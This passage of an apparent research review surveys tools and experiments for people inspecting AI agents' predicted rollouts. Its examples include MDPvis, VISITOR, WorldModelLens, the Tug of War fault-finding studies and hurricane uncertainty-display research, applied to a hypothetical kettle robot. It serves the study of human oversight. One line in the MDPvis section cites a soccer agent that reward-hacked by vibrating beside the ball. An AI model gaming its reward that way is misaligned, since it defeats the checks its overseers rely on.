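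A useful trial would hide a known number of hazardous rollouts, including some that no filter was written to catch, among many safe ones. One group of reviewers would use the display, and another would watch a sample of clips for the same length of time. Comparing the two groups' misses and false alarms would show whether the display helps, at least for that robot and those hazards.

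## Inspection tools for learning agents and reports of their use

Some people who build learning agents have made displays to help them find out why an agent misbehaves. Most of these displays show runs from a real game or a hand-written simulator, not from a learned world model, and their users look for bugs more than for hazards. The displays are still closer to rollout review than weather maps are, because what happens in each run depends on the agent's actions.

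### MDPvis: many simulated runs of one policy

The closest ancestor of a rollout display is MDPvis. McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*, developed it from a tool for wildfire management, where a policy decides whether to fight each fire or let it burn. A fire that burns today can stop other fires from spreading decades later, so testers have to look at long simulated futures. The tool takes a user from the whole set of rollouts down to one:

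1. Histograms show how each variable, such as the area burnt, is distributed at a chosen time step.
2. Fan charts show how each variable spreads out over time, with darker colours nearer the median.
3. The user selects a range of values, and every chart then shows only the rollouts within it.
4. Once few enough rollouts remain, the fan chart turns into separate lines. Clicking on a line brings up images of that rollout.

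The outermost band of the fan chart runs from the smallest value to the largest at each step. If one of the kettle robot's 1,280 rollouts hit the person, the lower edge of the distance chart would reach zero, and the reviewer could select and view that rollout. A functional boxplot can miss such a rollout or make it look normal.

McGregor and colleagues kept the extremes because, in their account, an agent's rollouts are different ways the world might respond, and a tester needs to see all of them. They contrast this with an ensemble display, which combines several predictions of one true outcome, so its viewers look for agreement.

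The paper lists 26 questions for testers. One, which is close to a safety reviewer's concern, is whether a policy carries a higher risk of catastrophe even though its average result is better. MDPvis can help answer this by displaying the difference between two policies' rollouts. Another question is whether the policy exploits a quirk of the simulator, for which the paper can only recommend exploring. Its example is a soccer-playing agent that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A few seconds of video would have revealed the problem, even though the agent would have looked excellent on a chart of rewards.

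MDPvis relies on people knowing what to expect. In one invented example from *Facilitating Testing and Debugging of Markov Decision Processes with Interactive Visualization* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2015), the user selects the largest fires and checks that they stop at a strip of land that an earlier fire had cleared. The paper separates testing, which exposes a failure, from debugging, which traces it to a cause and fixes it. A reviewer who only has to veto a plan can stop after testing.

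A hand-written simulator also makes inspection easier than a world model would, because its variables have names and it can display facts that the agent never receives, such as the wind acting on a simulated helicopter. A world model trained on camera images has no list of true variables to plot.

Speed matters too, because users of MDPvis keep asking for new rollouts. For slow simulators, *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) builds on a method that stitches together stored steps from earlier runs. That method works well when a few numbers describe the state but fails when many are needed, so it is unlikely to help with video.

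### DynamicsExplorer: one robot policy under changed physics

A policy that works in one simulator may fail when the physics changes a little. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a robot arm that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball through gates to the centre. The policy had been trained in simulation with a single friction value. The researchers tested it in 120 simulated runs, combining 12 starting positions with 10 friction values.

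The tool groups similar ball paths and draws each group as a shaded region on the maze. A linked parallel coordinates plot shows each group's friction, speed, distance travelled and number of frames. Two kinds of failure stood out. In some runs, mostly with high friction, the ball got stuck and the run lasted the maximum 400 frames. In others, mostly with low friction, the ball rolled past a gate it should have entered.

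The overshooting runs mainly began at the top right of the maze. The expert who had developed the policy had not expected the starting position to matter. The team then trained the policy for 300 more steps from that position only, and the overshooting disappeared in repeat tests. Training from random positions took around 10,000 steps to achieve the same result. A display that shows where failures cluster can therefore save a lot of training.

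The kettle robot's developers could copy the method by varying the fill level or the person's position and looking for groups of spills. They would need to change two features of the display. The software compares two paths by matching each point on one to the nearest point on the other, which hides unusual speeds. It also shades the regions where many paths go, so one stray path within a large group may not be visible.

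The tool also displays the policy's internal memory. The team took the pattern that preceded one overshoot and searched the other runs for it. In all six of the closest matches, the agent overshot at the same gate. Such a pattern could in principle serve as an early warning, but the team could not find any that held across the whole maze.

The evidence of usefulness comes from these cases and the opinion of one expert, who developed the policy. Failure was also easy to recognise, because the ball either reached the centre or didn't.

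### VISITOR: a map of states, tried by eight experts

Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) presented a more general tool, *VISITOR*, at the EuroVis visualization conference. They interviewed experts in reinforcement learning, who said they mostly judge behaviour by watching videos. VISITOR instead places every state from many runs on a flat map, with similar states close together, and draws each run as a line through its states. Another view marks the points where different agents diverge. A third maps the changes between states, along with the action taken, instead of the states. A linked chart shows the reward at each step.

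A map based on camera images would probably place frames with and without a thin stream of water together, as simple image distances do in clustering. VISITOR can also map the network's internal activity and link each state's positions on the two maps. If wet and dry laps also appeared in the same place on the internal map, a reviewer would have reason to doubt that the network distinguishes them.

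Eight experts tried the tool on recorded play from three Atari games, with about 20 minutes for each game. Six took part in a first round. Metz and colleagues then revised the tool and tested it with two of the six and two newcomers. Unusually for this field, they counted how many experts found particular things:

| Game | What there was to find | Experts who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Major events, such as the ball breaking through the wall | 8 of 8 |
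| Breakout | Shots the paddle narrowly missed because of an imprecise last move | 6 of 8 |
| Seaquest | The agent learning to surface for oxygen | 4 of 5 |
| Seaquest | The need to collect divers before refilling | 2 of 5 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Reward levelling off, and why | 6 of 6 |

The experts found the conspicuous events and more often overlooked the subtle ones. The sample is too small to conclude much more. If two of eight experts miss an event, the 95% confidence interval for the true share who would miss it runs from 3% to 65%. The study also had no comparison group, so the experts might have done as well with ordinary video.

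The map was the least successful part in the first round. Experts found it hard to interpret and sometimes overwhelming, and they mostly navigated by the reward chart and pictures of single states. Later versions did better, and the view that marks where agents diverge received an average rating of 5.5 out of 7. Relying on the reward chart is a concern for hazard review because, if the robot's reward ignores scalds, the chart won't direct a reviewer to them.

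Some tools show how an agent trained instead of how it behaves afterwards. *RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) plots the states an agent met in training, its confidence in its actions and the stability of its rewards. The paper demonstrates the tool on one simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, and reports no user test. A plot of training states could help a reviewer judge whether a rollout contains states unlike those the agent met in training.

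### WorldModelLens: access to the internals of world models

Unlike these tools, WorldModelLens was made for imagined rollouts. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Lens, Many Worlds* as a common interface to world models that work in quite different ways, including several versions of Dreamer, IRIS and TD-MPC2. Every model must supply four functions, which encode an observation, predict the next state, provide a starting state and draw a random sample. A model can also declare optional parts, such as a decoder or a reward predictor, and the software skips any analysis that needs a missing part.

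WorldModelLens is a programming library more than a finished display. It lets a researcher:

- record any internal value at any time step, under a fixed name
- start an imagined rollout from a chosen state and record it in the same way
- replay a rollout with one internal value changed, to measure what that value affects
- calculate a "surprise" score for each step

With z for the latent state, the surprise score is

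```
surprise[t] = KL( q(z | past, real image at t)  ‖  p(z | past) )
```

Here p is the model's prediction before it receives the image, q is its estimate afterwards, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. Calculating the score requires the real image, so it can help investigators after an accident, but reviewers can't use it to check a plan before the robot carries it out.

The paper's demonstration covers only one model, I-JEPA, which predicts hidden parts of an image in a latent space. I-JEPA takes no actions and has no decoder, so the demonstration involves no candidate plans or imagined video. Challagundla and colleagues compared the image patches the model attended to most with the patches that most affected its prediction. In three of four layers, the two rankings had no clear relation. A display that highlighted the attended patches would therefore often point the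 reviewer to the wrong part of the image.

Recording everything is also slow. In preliminary measurements, one step took about 0.2 seconds without the library and 1.36 seconds with full recording. A 30-step rollout with full recording would therefore take about 41 seconds, which is too long for a robot to wait before moving. With the recording points in place but inactive, a step took only about 12% longer than without the library.

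The paper describes the software as an early version and reports no user tests. On the funding site Manifund, the team lists hallucination analysis and safety audits among its goals.

Better access would not help if the prediction lacked the relevant object. Yao and colleagues ran a ball detector on imagined frames from Breakout. It found the ball in 86.4% of the frames from DIAMOND, 5.1% of those from STORM and none of the 1,992 from DreamerV3. The detector may have missed some balls, and the STORM model came from an interrupted training run. Even so, a reviewer viewing those DreamerV3 rollouts in any of these tools might well have seen no ball.

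### The Tug of War case study

The most detailed report of people checking a learned model's predictions is *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, by Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021). Their agent plays Tug of War, a two-player strategy game that their laboratory built with the StarCraft 2 engine. Each player has a base in each of the map's two lanes. Every 30 seconds, the players choose a lane and buy buildings there, which produce soldiers that march towards the enemy. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If nobody has won after 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

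Before each wave, the agent searches a tree of possible futures with three learned parts. One ranks the available actions, one predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, and one estimates the chance of winning from there. The search works as follows:

1. Take the agent's 20 most promising actions and the opponent's 10 most promising replies, and predict the result of each of the 200 combinations.
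2. From each result, do the same with five actions and three replies, which gives 200 × 15 = 3,000 predicted states one minute ahead.
3. Estimate the chance of winning from each of these.
4. Work backwards, on the assumption that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the agent, and choose the best first action.

Each decision therefore involves 3,200 predicted states, and a full game of 40 decisions involves 128,000. A person inspecting one state per second would cover about a ninth of a game in four hours.

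The interface opens the tree one branch at a time, so users don't have to view most of this material. A user first watches a replay of the game and picks a decision to inspect. A chart shows the estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 actions. The tree then opens with only the path the agent rates best for both sides. The user can add the next-best action at any point or follow a branch to its end. Each predicted state appears as a small diagram with soldiers, buildings and a health bar for each base.

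Five people used it: three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's main designers. They worked together for about four hours over several sessions and found these faults, among others:

| What the model predicted | Why it was wrong |
|---|---|
| A badly damaged base had more health one wave later | Damage in this game is permanent |
| The opponent had two soldiers of a type called Immortals | The opponent had no building that could produce them |
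| The number of soldiers in one lane depended on purchases in the other | Purchases in one lane do not affect the other |
| The agent still had a chance of winning after losing a base | The game would already have ended |
| Two nearly identical futures ended with the destruction of different bases | Such similar positions should have similar outcomes |

The agent made basic errors even though it was a strong player, probably better than most people with some experience of the game. The team suspected gaps in the training data. The agent usually won, so late in training it rarely saw its own bases close to destruction.

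Most of these predictions break the rules of the game, so a person can recognise the faults without knowing what actually happened next. The last prediction breaks no rule but conflicts with a similar one. Plausible errors are as hard to catch here as in a video. If the model predicts that eight soldiers survive when the correct number is three, nobody could tell from a single state that the prediction is wrong.

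The interface also depended on readable states. The agent plans with counts of soldiers and buildings, which a diagram can show exactly. Lam and colleagues expect the approach to be harder when an agent searches in a learned latent space, as most of the robot planners described earlier do. A decoder could turn latent states into images, but it can add errors.

### How the team chose where to look

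To choose which decisions to inspect, the team had the agent play many games and kept 13 that it lost, assuming that bad predictions had contributed to the losses. Early decisions proved unhelpful because nearly every action had the same estimated chance of winning. The team then concentrated on decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning and on those where the estimate varied visibly from one action to another.

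A sudden drop in the agent's estimated chance of success is a sensible clue that a prediction may be wrong. If the estimate is 80% before a wave and 30% after it, then either the agent was unlucky or one of the estimates was wrong. The tree from just before the drop contains the predictions to check.

This clue is much less useful for a hazard that the agent does not count as a loss. Suppose the kettle robot estimates only its chance of delivering the kettle. If it splashes boiling water on the person and then delivers the kettle, the estimate might rise from 90% to 95% to 100%, with no drop to investigate. The run also counts as a success, so it would never enter a collection of failures like the 13 lost games. Comparing the estimates for different actions has the same weakness, since a route that scalds the person and one that doesn't may have equal chances of delivery.

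The designers could train a second estimate, for the chance of a scald, and look for sudden rises in it. But that again covers only hazards that someone has listed. To find others, a team could also inspect randomly chosen decisions, including some from successful runs. Random checks find faults more slowly, but they include runs that the agent's own score would never flag.

Drops have another limitation for a reviewer who must act before a robot moves. The Tug of War study used finished games, in which real events had exposed the agent's mistakes, but this reviewer has only the imagined future. If the model fails to predict a spill, even a well-designed scald estimate will stay flat.

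### What reports of this kind can establish

The case study shows that people can find real faults in a learned model's predictions, at least when they built the system and can read its states. It also shows that they can then automate the search for more cases. After the team noticed the base that regained health, they wrote a script to look for the same error in every tree from six lost games. They found it in four of the six, at the decision just before the agent lost, and the predicted health sometimes rose by more than 10%. A developer could have written that script without the interface, but apparently nobody had thought to check for the error until they saw it.

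The script counts only one type of error, and only in games the agent lost, so it does not measure how common the error was in general. It is also unknown how many other kinds of fault those trees contained, so the team may have found a good share of them or missed most. Lam and colleagues compare an unguided search to looking for a needle in a haystack and accept that their success in picking promising decisions may not carry over to other cases.

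One way to estimate the number of missed faults is to have two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 12 kinds of fault, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team has found half of what the first team found, so it has perhaps found half of everything, which suggests a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if some faults are much easier to see than others, because both teams will find the easy ones. The five people in the case study worked as a single group, so their results cannot be used to make this rough estimate.

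The result is also limited because the participants were experts, whom Lam and colleagues chose as the likely first users of such a tool. A safety reviewer may not have built the robot and may not know which predictions its model tends to get wrong. Later experiments with the Tug of War agent tested more directly how well people find its faults.

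## Experiments on how people read ensemble and uncertainty displays

A display of rollouts is useful only if reviewers read it correctly. Psychologists have tested how people read such displays mainly with hurricane forecasts, where a misreading can lead someone to stay when they should evacuate. Most participants were students, the displays were flat maps or simple charts, and in nearly every task participants judged what would probably happen. A reviewer of the kettle robot instead has to judge whether any of the imagined futures could hurt someone, and a display that suits one of these judgments can be a bad choice for the other.

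### Cones that look like growing storms

The best-known uncertainty display is the US National Hurricane Center's "cone of uncertainty", which widens along a storm's predicted path. Scientific American's *Visualizing Uncertain Weather* explains that the cone encloses a series of circles around the storm's predicted positions 12, 24, 36 hours ahead and so on. Each circle is large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from a five-year period. The cone widens because later positions are harder to predict, and its width does not depend on the storm's size.

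Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested whether people confuse uncertainty about a storm's path with the storm's size or strength. They showed 179 students either a forecast cone or a set of possible storm tracks, along with the storm's current size or wind speed. The students were told to assume that the storm reached an oil rig, marked by a red dot, and to choose the storm's size or wind speed on arrival from a nine-step scale. Neither display indicated that the size or wind speed would change. When the rig was on the storm's central path, students who saw the cone chose a size 0.69 steps larger and a wind speed 0.85 steps higher than students who saw the tracks.

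Afterwards, 70% of the cone group agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, compared with 39% of the track group. The difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a change of display. But only 53% of the track group correctly agreed that the forecasters were less certain about the path as time passed, compared with 39% of the cone group.

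Padilla and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Ruginski and colleagues with five displays: three versions of the cone, a single line and a set of tracks. One cone was graded, with stronger colour where the storm was more likely to go. With all three cones, including the graded one, people mistakenly expected more damage on the central path at a later time than at an earlier one. With the tracks, they expected less damage at the later time.

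A reviewer could make the same mistake with a tube drawn around the kettle's predicted paths. The tube would widen towards the end of the three seconds as small differences between rollouts build up, and the reviewer might think the widening means the robot will swing the kettle more wildly.

A written warning may not be enough to prevent this. The hurricane map already has a note saying that the cone does not show the storm's size. *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition* (Padilla, 2018) cites work by Boone and colleagues in which explanations reduced misconceptions about the cone but did not consistently change people's decisions.

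### Danger where a line happens to pass

Displays that draw separate storm tracks lead to a different error, in which people judge a place to be at greater risk because a track crosses it. The tracks are only a sample of the paths a storm could take, so the storm is about as likely to hit a town between two tracks as a town under one. Padilla and colleagues asked 43 students which of two oil rigs, about 100 km apart, would suffer more damage. One of the rigs always lay under a track. When the rig nearer the centre of the forecast lay under the track, students picked the farther rig in only 12 of 688 trials. When the farther rig lay under the track, they picked it in 304 of 688, or 44%. The bias also appeared in a second experiment with 35 students, who could also answer that the damage would be equal.

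In her later experiments, Padilla varied the number of tracks. Two hundred students rated the damage to a single rig from 1 (none) to 7 (severe). In one forecast of each matched pair, a track crossed the rig. In the other, Padilla had moved that track to the mirror-image position across the storm's central path. The two ratings should have been about the same.

| Tracks in the display | Average rating, rig under a track | Average rating, rig not under a track | Difference |
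|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.55 | 2.84 | 1.71 |
| 17 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 1.28 |
| 33 | 3.98 | 2.80 | 1.18 |
| 65 | 4.24 | 2.68 | 1.56 |

The difference was about 30% smaller with 33 tracks than with 9, but it grew again with 65. One reason may be that a dense display looks complete. Among students who saw 9 tracks, 63% knew that the forecast did not show every possible path, compared with 42% of those who saw 65.

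Instructions helped more than extra tracks. Two more groups of 40 students watched a short video before they rated the nine-track forecasts. One video explained generally where the tracks come from and cut the difference from 1.70 points to 0.96. The other, longer video described this mistake, let viewers practise avoiding it, and cut the difference to 0.66. After the longer video, 90% of the students correctly answered a question about whether a place under a track was more likely to be hit, so the bias seems to persist even in people who know the correct answer.

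For a hazard reviewer, overrating the danger under a line does little harm, because even one path in nine that takes the kettle into the person's knee is reason enough to reject the plan. It is more worrying that the same bias could make a gap between two lines look safe. If the kettle's paths pass on both sides of the person's foot and none crosses it, the reviewer should ask for more rollouts. Drawing each path as wide as the kettle, instead of as a thin line, would also close some of the gaps that only look safe.

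### A few tracks to represent the rest

Drawing only a few representative tracks also avoids clutter. *Effective Visualizations of the Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts* (Liu, 2017) describes a method that finds the track dividing the ensemble in half, then divides each half the same way, repeating until there are 7, 15 or 63 tracks. This approach later appeared in a journal paper, *Visualizing Uncertain Tropical Cyclone Predictions using Representative Samples* (Liu, Padilla and colleagues, 2019).

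The dissertation reports preliminary results from 56 participants, who rated damage from 1 to 7 at various distances from the centre of the forecast. With 7 tracks, ratings fell by about 2.1 points for each unit of distance, with one unit equal to the official forecast error. With 63 tracks, they fell by about 1.7. Liu takes the gentler fall as a sign that people understood the tracks as a spread of possibilities. Fifteen tracks had no measurable advantage over 7, but adding colours for the storm's strength and circles for its size made the ratings fall more gradually.

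The 15-track version covers about 87.5% of the ensemble's spread, because repeated halving leaves a sixteenth of the tracks beyond the outermost line on each side. If the kettle robot's plan has 160 rollouts, about 10 could pass closer to the person than any path on the screen. Liu also found that the selected tracks understate how much the storm's speed varies, and speed matters a good deal for a robot carrying boiling water.

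### Hard edges, soft edges and moving dots

A boundary can make people treat a gradual risk as all or nothing. In *The Impact of Familiarity on Visualizations of Spatial Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues asked 42 students to make 288 decisions each about whether to evacuate a town, half with a cone and half with 50 small dots that moved along possible storm paths. About half of the students attended a university in an area of Florida with frequent hurricanes, and the rest were in Colorado, which has none.

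With the cone, the Florida students evacuated 78% of the towns inside it and 21% of those outside. With the moving dots, evacuation rates in both groups fell gradually with distance from the predicted path, and people evacuated towns farther from the path than they did with the cone.

Experience with hurricanes did not correct the effect of the boundary. With either display, the Florida students evacuated a narrower area than the Colorado students, even though a hurricane had closed the Florida campus for 10 days about six months earlier. Their city had been just outside the forecast cone three days before that storm arrived. Witt and colleagues suggest that people who live with hurricanes may have become used to false alarms.

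The experiment set no penalty for a needless evacuation or a missed one, so it had no correct cut-off, and a wider evacuation area was not necessarily a better decision. Witt and colleagues also mention earlier work in which static tracks led to decisions similar to those made with the moving dots, so the benefit probably comes from showing separate possibilities, whether or not they move.

In a larger experiment with 133 participants, Liu compared four displays of where a storm might be in 48 hours. Participants rated damage to an oil platform from 1 to 9. The table gives the average drop in the rating for every 10 km from the centre.

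| Display | Drop per 10 km | Share who thought it showed the hurricane's size |
|---|---|---|
| One region with a 66% chance of containing the storm's centre | 0.21 | 58% |
| Three nested regions (33%, 66% and 92%) | 0.16 | 41% |
| Animated icons at possible positions | 0.12 | 38% |
| Animated circles at possible positions, drawn to the storm's size | 0.21 | 59% |

Only the last display showed the storm's size. People were just as likely to think the plain 66% region showed size, so the misreading is not limited to cones.

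Soft edges have had mixed results. Ruginski's graded cone still misled people about damage over time. But Padilla describes an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues on the blue dot that marks a user's position in Google Maps. When the dot's edge was blurred instead of sharp, people were less likely to rely on whether a place was inside or outside it.

A colour scale that fades unlikely outcomes would be risky in hazard review, because the rare spill would be the faintest thing in the picture. Fading uncertain predictions has a similar drawback, since an unfamiliar situation may be both uncertain and dangerous. An outline or warning symbol could mark unreliable parts of the image and leave the kettle and the person fully visible.

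### Animated samples

Of these displays, the hypothetical outcome plot comes closest to a set of rollouts. It is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested it on 288 online workers in three groups of 96. The workers imagined that scientists had measured chemicals A, B and C in many vials of seawater, then answered questions such as how many vials out of 100 contained more of B than A.

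One group saw animations that changed frame every 0.4 seconds. Each frame had a line for the amount of each chemical in one vial. Another group saw error bars, which marked the average and the range that held 95% of the vials. The third saw violin plots, shapes that are wider at more common amounts. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
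|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A above a marked level? (amounts vary little) | 5% or 95% | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| Is A above a marked level? (amounts vary a lot) | 12% or 88% | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Is B greater than A? | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| Is B greater than A? | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Is B greater than A? (the two rise and fall together) | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| Is B greater than both A and C? | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

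Viewers of the animation did far better at comparing chemicals. They could check which line was higher in each frame, while the other groups had to combine two separate ranges in their heads. When the two chemicals rose and fell together, the static charts lacked the information needed for a correct answer.

This advantage should also apply to the kettle. Suppose the kettle passes at a height of 60 to 80 cm and the person's knee is at 50 to 65 cm. The ranges overlap, but if the robot lifts the kettle whenever the knee rises, the two may never touch. The separate ranges don't show whether they touch, but an image from a single rollout shows the kettle and knee at the same moment.

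The results are less encouraging for rare events. When the correct answer was 5% or 95%, viewers of the animation were wrong by an average of 14 percentage points. A reviewer who made errors that large could not reliably tell a plan that spills 2% of the time from one that spills 15%. Hullman and colleagues expected animation to work especially well for very rare and very common outcomes, because the exceptions are easy to notice and count, but their results did not clearly support this.

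Even a perfect viewer is limited by the number of frames. If an outcome occurs in a share p of cases, and someone counts it over n frames, the standard deviation of their estimate is

```
√( p · (1 − p) / n )
```

If an outcome's true share is 66%, an estimate from 25 frames is usually within 19 points of the truth, and an estimate from 100 frames is usually within about 9. The typical participant viewed 89 frames per question, which takes about 36 seconds. That is well short of the 149 rollouts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one scald if scalds occur in 2% of rollouts.

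These frames were also much simpler than a robot video. Each contained one to three lines, which a viewer can take in at a glance, whereas a kettle rollout lasts three seconds, so watching 89 of them would take about four and a half minutes. The software could instead show one still from each rollout, taken when the kettle is closest to the person. This would bring the time back to 36 seconds, but the viewer would miss a spill that happened earlier or later.

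Animation can also confuse viewers. In Liu's experiment with 133 people, every display showed the storm at a single time, yet 41% of those who saw either animation thought it showed time passing, compared with none of those who saw the single static region. A reviewer of rollouts might likewise mistake a switch to another rollout for a sudden movement by the robot, so the display should mark each switch, for example with a blank frame and a new number.

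### How forecasters work with ensembles

Working forecasters have more control over the display than the participants in these experiments did. Zhang and colleagues observed two weather and climate experts, who first located areas of high uncertainty and then worked out how far each one extended. The experts had to select the regions one by one by hand, which took a long time. They wanted software to suggest interesting values to plot, but they also wanted to be able to change the settings because their goals differed from one situation to the next.

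In the hurricane experiments, a dot or circle marked the rig or town, so participants had to judge the risk there but not work out where to look. A hazard reviewer often has to do both. The person beside the kettle's path is an obvious place to check, but a trailing cable or a child's hand on the worktop may not be. The error rates from these experiments therefore leave out one of the main ways to miss a hazard, which is failing to look in the right place.

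Practitioners also wanted information that the experiments did not measure. Meteorologists at the National Hurricane Center told Liu that an early display of possible storm positions covered too little of the area likely to have hurricane-force winds. An emergency-management representative there stressed the need to know when the storm would arrive and how strong it would be by then. In the kitchen, the reviewer similarly needs to know how far a splash could reach and whether the leg and the kettle will be in the same place at the same time.

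Expertise changes how much a good display helps. In *Thinking About the Weather* (2010), Hegarty and colleagues made the relevant information on weather maps stand out more. This had no effect on accuracy before participants learned the meteorological principles the task required, but improved it afterwards. Similarly, a reviewer may need to learn how kettles spill and which mistakes the world model tends to make before highlighting helps much.

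These experiments also put participants under little time pressure. Those in the evacuation experiment could take as long as they liked over each decision, and Hullman's participants had up to 30 minutes for nine screens. Someone who had to approve each of a robot's movements would have only a few seconds. They could well make more errors under that pressure than the participants did, particularly with animations, which take time to watch.

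### Matching the display to the kettle reviewer's question

Hullman and colleagues note that the easiest chart for any particular question is one that shows the answer. They could have plotted B minus A, for example, but their experiment was meant to compare general-purpose displays. A safety reviewer has no reason to avoid such a chart. If the worry is a collision, the software can measure how close the kettle comes to the person in each rollout and plot that distance.

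A quantile dotplot summarises a set of outcomes with a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each stands for 5%, and the lowest is usually placed at the 2.5th percentile. If the kettle touches the person in 2% of rollouts, no dot will show a collision. For a hazard search, it would be better to draw one dot for every rollout and let the reviewer click on the lowest ones to play the clips.

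The table applies the findings to the rollouts of a single plan. The entries for hazards are inferences, because no one in these experiments had to search for a rare dangerous outcome.

| Display | "What will probably happen?" | "Could any of these futures hurt someone?" |
|---|---|---|
| Band or tube around most rollouts | Gives a quick overview, but people may misread its width or edge | Unsuitable, because the dangerous rollout may lie outside it |
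| A few representative paths | Suitable | Unsuitable, because the selection leaves out extremes |
| Every path | Suitable until the lines become too crowded | Better, though gaps between lines may look safe |
| Animated samples | Suitable, especially for comparing two moving things | Useful only with enough frames and a viewer who notices a brief event |
| One dot per rollout for the closest approach | Shows typical distances but not the route | Probably the best choice for collisions |

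The dots work only for hazards that the software can measure. A reviewer could reasonably use them to check every rollout for collisions, then spend the remaining time watching randomly chosen clips from the rollouts that passed, looking for other hazards, such as a sleeve catching on the kettle's handle.

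## Experiments in which people look for faults in an agent's plans

People who check an agent's plans have to find the problem themselves, unlike the participants in the hurricane experiments. A few experiments have measured how well they do this. The experiment closest to rollout review uses the Tug of War agent. This time the reviewers had not built the agent, and the researchers knew in advance which faults it had.

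### Ten known faults in the Tug of War agent

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked 65 people to search the agent's predicted futures for ten faults. All had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a class in AI. Thirty-three followed a fixed procedure called After-Action Review for AI, and 32 searched without it.

The US Army devised after-action reviews in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted them for judging an AI agent. The version in the experiment has seven steps:

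1. A facilitator explains the domain, in this case the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. For one decision, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. The reviewer describes what did happen.
5. The reviewer explains why it happened.
6. The reviewer writes down the lesson from that decision, such as what the agent should change.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for every decision, the reviewer writes down the overall lessons.

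Everyone in the experiment had a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, predicted the agent's next purchase, watched what it bought and described it. They then opened a diagram of five of the 20 actions the agent had compared, with the states it predicted up to two waves ahead, and clicked on anything that looked wrong. People in the procedure group also had to say why each problem occurred and what they would change, and they could label the problem. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the other group could move around the diagram freely. Both groups reviewed two decisions and had between 10 and 40 minutes for each.

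| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all ten faults | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Recall, five wrong predictions of the next state | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| Recall, five wrong estimates of who would win | 20.8% | 7.5% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Recall is the share of the faults that a person found, so people missed about 77% of the faults with the procedure and 92% without it. Precision is the share of a person's reports that identified a real fault. Both measures are approximate, because a person earned half the credit for marking the right place and half for describing the fault correctly. Recall roughly tripled with the procedure. Khanna and colleagues write that the procedure made people almost six times as likely to find a given fault, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

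Nobody in the group without the procedure found fault number 6. The game's two lanes do not affect each other. In three neighbouring futures, both players did the same things in the top lane, so that lane should have looked identical in all three, but in one it had one fewer marine. To notice this, a person has to compare three small pictures and remember the rule about lanes.

It was also the only fault that the researchers had not exaggerated. All ten had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated the other nine because people in pilot sessions rarely found subtle faults. In one case, they edited the prediction to show 21 marines in a lane where the agent had only four buildings that could produce them. People would presumably have missed even more of the faults without these edits.

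Other conditions also made the faults easier to find. Participants knew that the agent would lose, each diagram contained five faults, and the researchers had cut the diagrams down to parts that included the faults. But Khanna and colleagues think that two-hour sessions were too short for the task, and some participants used their labels to record that they had run out of time. Dikkala, Khanna and colleagues explain in *Doing Remote Controlled Studies with Humans* that, because of the pandemic, people also took part from home, where the researchers could not see them or control distractions.

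### What the review procedure adds

The participants who followed the procedure also spent significantly longer on both decisions, so part of their advantage may have come from the extra time. The experiment cannot separate the effect of time from the effects of the questions, the labels and the row-by-row order. The two groups' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly, although 14 of the 65 participants did not fill in that questionnaire.

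The labels suggest how the successful searchers worked. People scored higher if their labels referred to counting, to the rules of the game or to the agent's reasoning, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. One participant noticed that a predicted state listed nine marines but showed only six on the map. The correlations may arise only because careful people write better labels, but checking that quantities agree would be easy to teach. The kettle robot's reviewer could check whether the water level falls without water appearing anywhere else.

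The procedure would have to change to be used before a robot moves, because step 4 is about what has already happened. The reviewer could instead write down what the robot should do, play the rollout and compare the two.

Using several reviewers would also help in principle. If five people search independently and each has a 23% chance of finding any given fault, together they will find about 73% of the faults. If each has an 8% chance, they will find about 34%. These figures are optimistic because some faults are hard for everyone to find, as fault 6 was for all 32 people without the procedure. More reviewers also means more false reports. Even with the procedure, fewer than one report in five was of a real fault, which in a kitchen could mean rejecting many safe plans.

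Better displays may therefore help little if people don't know how to search them. Alan Fern, one of the researchers, says in Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* that good visualization tools are "only part of the story".

### Whether it helps to see the predicted future

Both groups in that experiment saw the same predicted futures, so it could not test whether the futures were useful. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, describe a smaller study that did. Eleven people saw the agent's tree of predicted states, and another 11 saw only its score for each action. The people with the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the display, compared with 20 from the others. Nine of the 48 statements and four of the 20 reported flaws. That category included remarks from people who found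 the display confusing, so these numbers are not counts of real faults.

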